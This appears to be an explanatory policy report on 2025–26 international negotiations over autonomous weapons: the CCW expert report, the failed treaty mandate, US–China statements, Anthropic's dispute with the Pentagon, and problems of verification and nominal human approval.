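A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent three years looking for wording that every state in the talks could accept. The group works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The convention's 128 member states add a separate protocol for each type of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it.

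The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. As 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) summarises it, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should set suitable limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. Responsibility for using a weapon "cannot be transferred" to a machine.

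These points cover all four legal tasks, but mostly in general terms, and they apply only to autonomous weapons. The report's definition excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing, so it leaves out decision-support systems.

Some of the firmer language was dropped during the negotiations. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, would have restricted the weapons to "military objects". By August 2026 a restriction on targets was gone, and the ICRC asked for one that would limit the weapons to objectives that are military by nature. The December draft also prohibited using the weapons when the user could not anticipate and limit their effects. The ICRC later complained that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not reach the final text. Austria blamed a few delegations for making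 fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the machine-generated transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France and the United States said the group still had to settle how states should review weapons after modifying them.

The wording on control is open to wide interpretation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had earlier asked whether someone must always exercise direct control while a weapon selects and strikes a target, or whether control beforehand can be enough. Italy's delegate said that the agreed text allows people to exercise control directly or indirectly. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control.

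A commander could therefore launch the drone over the town and say that she had controlled it when she set its area and time limit. The attack's legality would still depend on the older rules about distinction, proportionality and precautions, over which the dispute began. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the experts' progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

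### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's review conference in Geneva was to decide whether to begin those negotiations. The member states could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, and the conference closed in the early hours of Saturday 21 November (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

Instead, they told the experts to draft an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The experts will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028, starting on 1 March 2027. In their 2028 report, they must recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. This is some progress, because the previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument. The experts must still agree on the draft by consensus.

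The United States wanted a non-binding document. In a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 described, it argued that states could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version by the end of 2029.

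Testing standards may be obsolete in a few years, so flexibility is a good reason to keep them out of a treaty. It is a weaker reason to have no binding rules, since states could put the main prohibitions in the treaty and the technical details in an annex that is easier to amend.

Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance but wanted each state to choose the form of control. According to Jurist, Russia also raised procedural objections at the conference and cited its earlier paper asking the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

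Hardly anyone disputes that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about what it requires. Russia's position would let each state decide for itself. Austria warned that this would produce many national interpretations and weaken the law. It also argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining differences.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, published the most widely quoted figure for the other side in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Many of these governments argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria and six others, including Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol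 by the end of that year. They said states should settle the remaining questions while negotiating, instead of discussing them all again first.

In September 2025, 42 states said the experts' draft was a good enough basis to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The majority could take the issue to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by vote. On 29 October, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The Assembly could start its own treaty talks, but it could not make those six countries join the resulting treaty. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned against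 moving them outside the convention because it feared this would deepen the divisions.

### Promises outside the treaty talks

The United States and China may have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to this. Voice of America reported that month that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its published account.

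An agreement on all military decisions would be much broader than the nuclear one, and unlike the UN report it could cover decision-support systems. But without a text, nobody can say which decisions it covers or what "involved" means. The word describes both an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name and a commander who launches a drone and doesn't monitor it afterward.

Companies can also limit how their software is used. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the Maven system used in Iran. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them.

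On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of its software. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither preliminary ruling decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

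OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The wording OpenAI published bars the military from using the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The agreement cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, so that version was still the Pentagon's reference in early 2026. Because the directive calls for appropriate human judgment rather than control of each strike, the restriction may rule out little.

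The dispute shows that a supplier's limit is a fragile safeguard, because a government can punish the supplier or buy from a competitor. Anthropic's limit also applied only to fully autonomous weapons, so it did not stop the Pentagon from using Claude in Maven to help people choose targets.

### Verification, rivals and signatures

Inspectors could not tell from a satellite photograph whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire, though they could count missiles that way. A software update could allow a drone that used to wait for an operator to attack by itself. Debris helps only a little, since even the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia left some doubt about who or what chose the target.

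This is a serious objection to any treaty that depends on inspections, but much of humanitarian law doesn't depend on them. Nobody inspects armies to make sure they will accept surrenders, and the protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system either. Some of the ICRC's limits would be easier to check than others. If a drone kills a man alone in a field, investigators have reason to suspect somebody broke the ban on targeting people. A 30-minute time limit would be almost impossible to check without the army's own logs.

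A state may also fear that it will obey the rules and its enemy will not. This fear has already weakened the treaty banning landmines, which Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left in the winter of 2025–26 because of the threat from Russia. An army that obeyed the rules could be at a large disadvantage if jamming cut off contact with its drones while the enemy's drones were free to keep seeking and attacking targets on their own. A navy would be less affected, since even the ICRC's strict rules would let it keep its close-in guns.

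Rivals' behaviour is a stronger argument against some limits than against others. An army that cannot use autonomous drones against enemy tanks may lose a battle. It is less clear that an army would lose because it had to keep the drones out of inhabited towns, although an enemy might move its tanks into a town to take advantage of that limit. An army's existing duties to civilians also still apply when its enemy ignores them, so the enemy's violations would not permit indiscriminate attacks.

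The most direct objection to requiring human control is that the approval may become a formality. Suppose a treaty kept autonomous weapons out of towns but allowed strikes there if a person approved each target. An army could comply by having one officer press a key every 19 seconds throughout her shift. Her drones would not legally count as autonomous weapons, so the treaty's limits on time, area and the presence of civilians would not apply to them. Civilians in the town could be worse off than under a rule that kept the drones out.

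A treaty could reduce this risk by regulating the approval itself. It might require a second source for each target, limit the number of approvals per hour, and make the army record the officer's refusals. The right limit would depend on the kind of target. If the officer had approved 3,000 targets and refused none, an investigator would have good reason to ask how she made her decisions. But an army could falsify these records, for example by inventing a few refusals.

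Even a hurried approval does some good. A drone that needs approval cannot strike after it loses contact, and the officer may occasionally notice a mistake. Investigators would also have a person to question.
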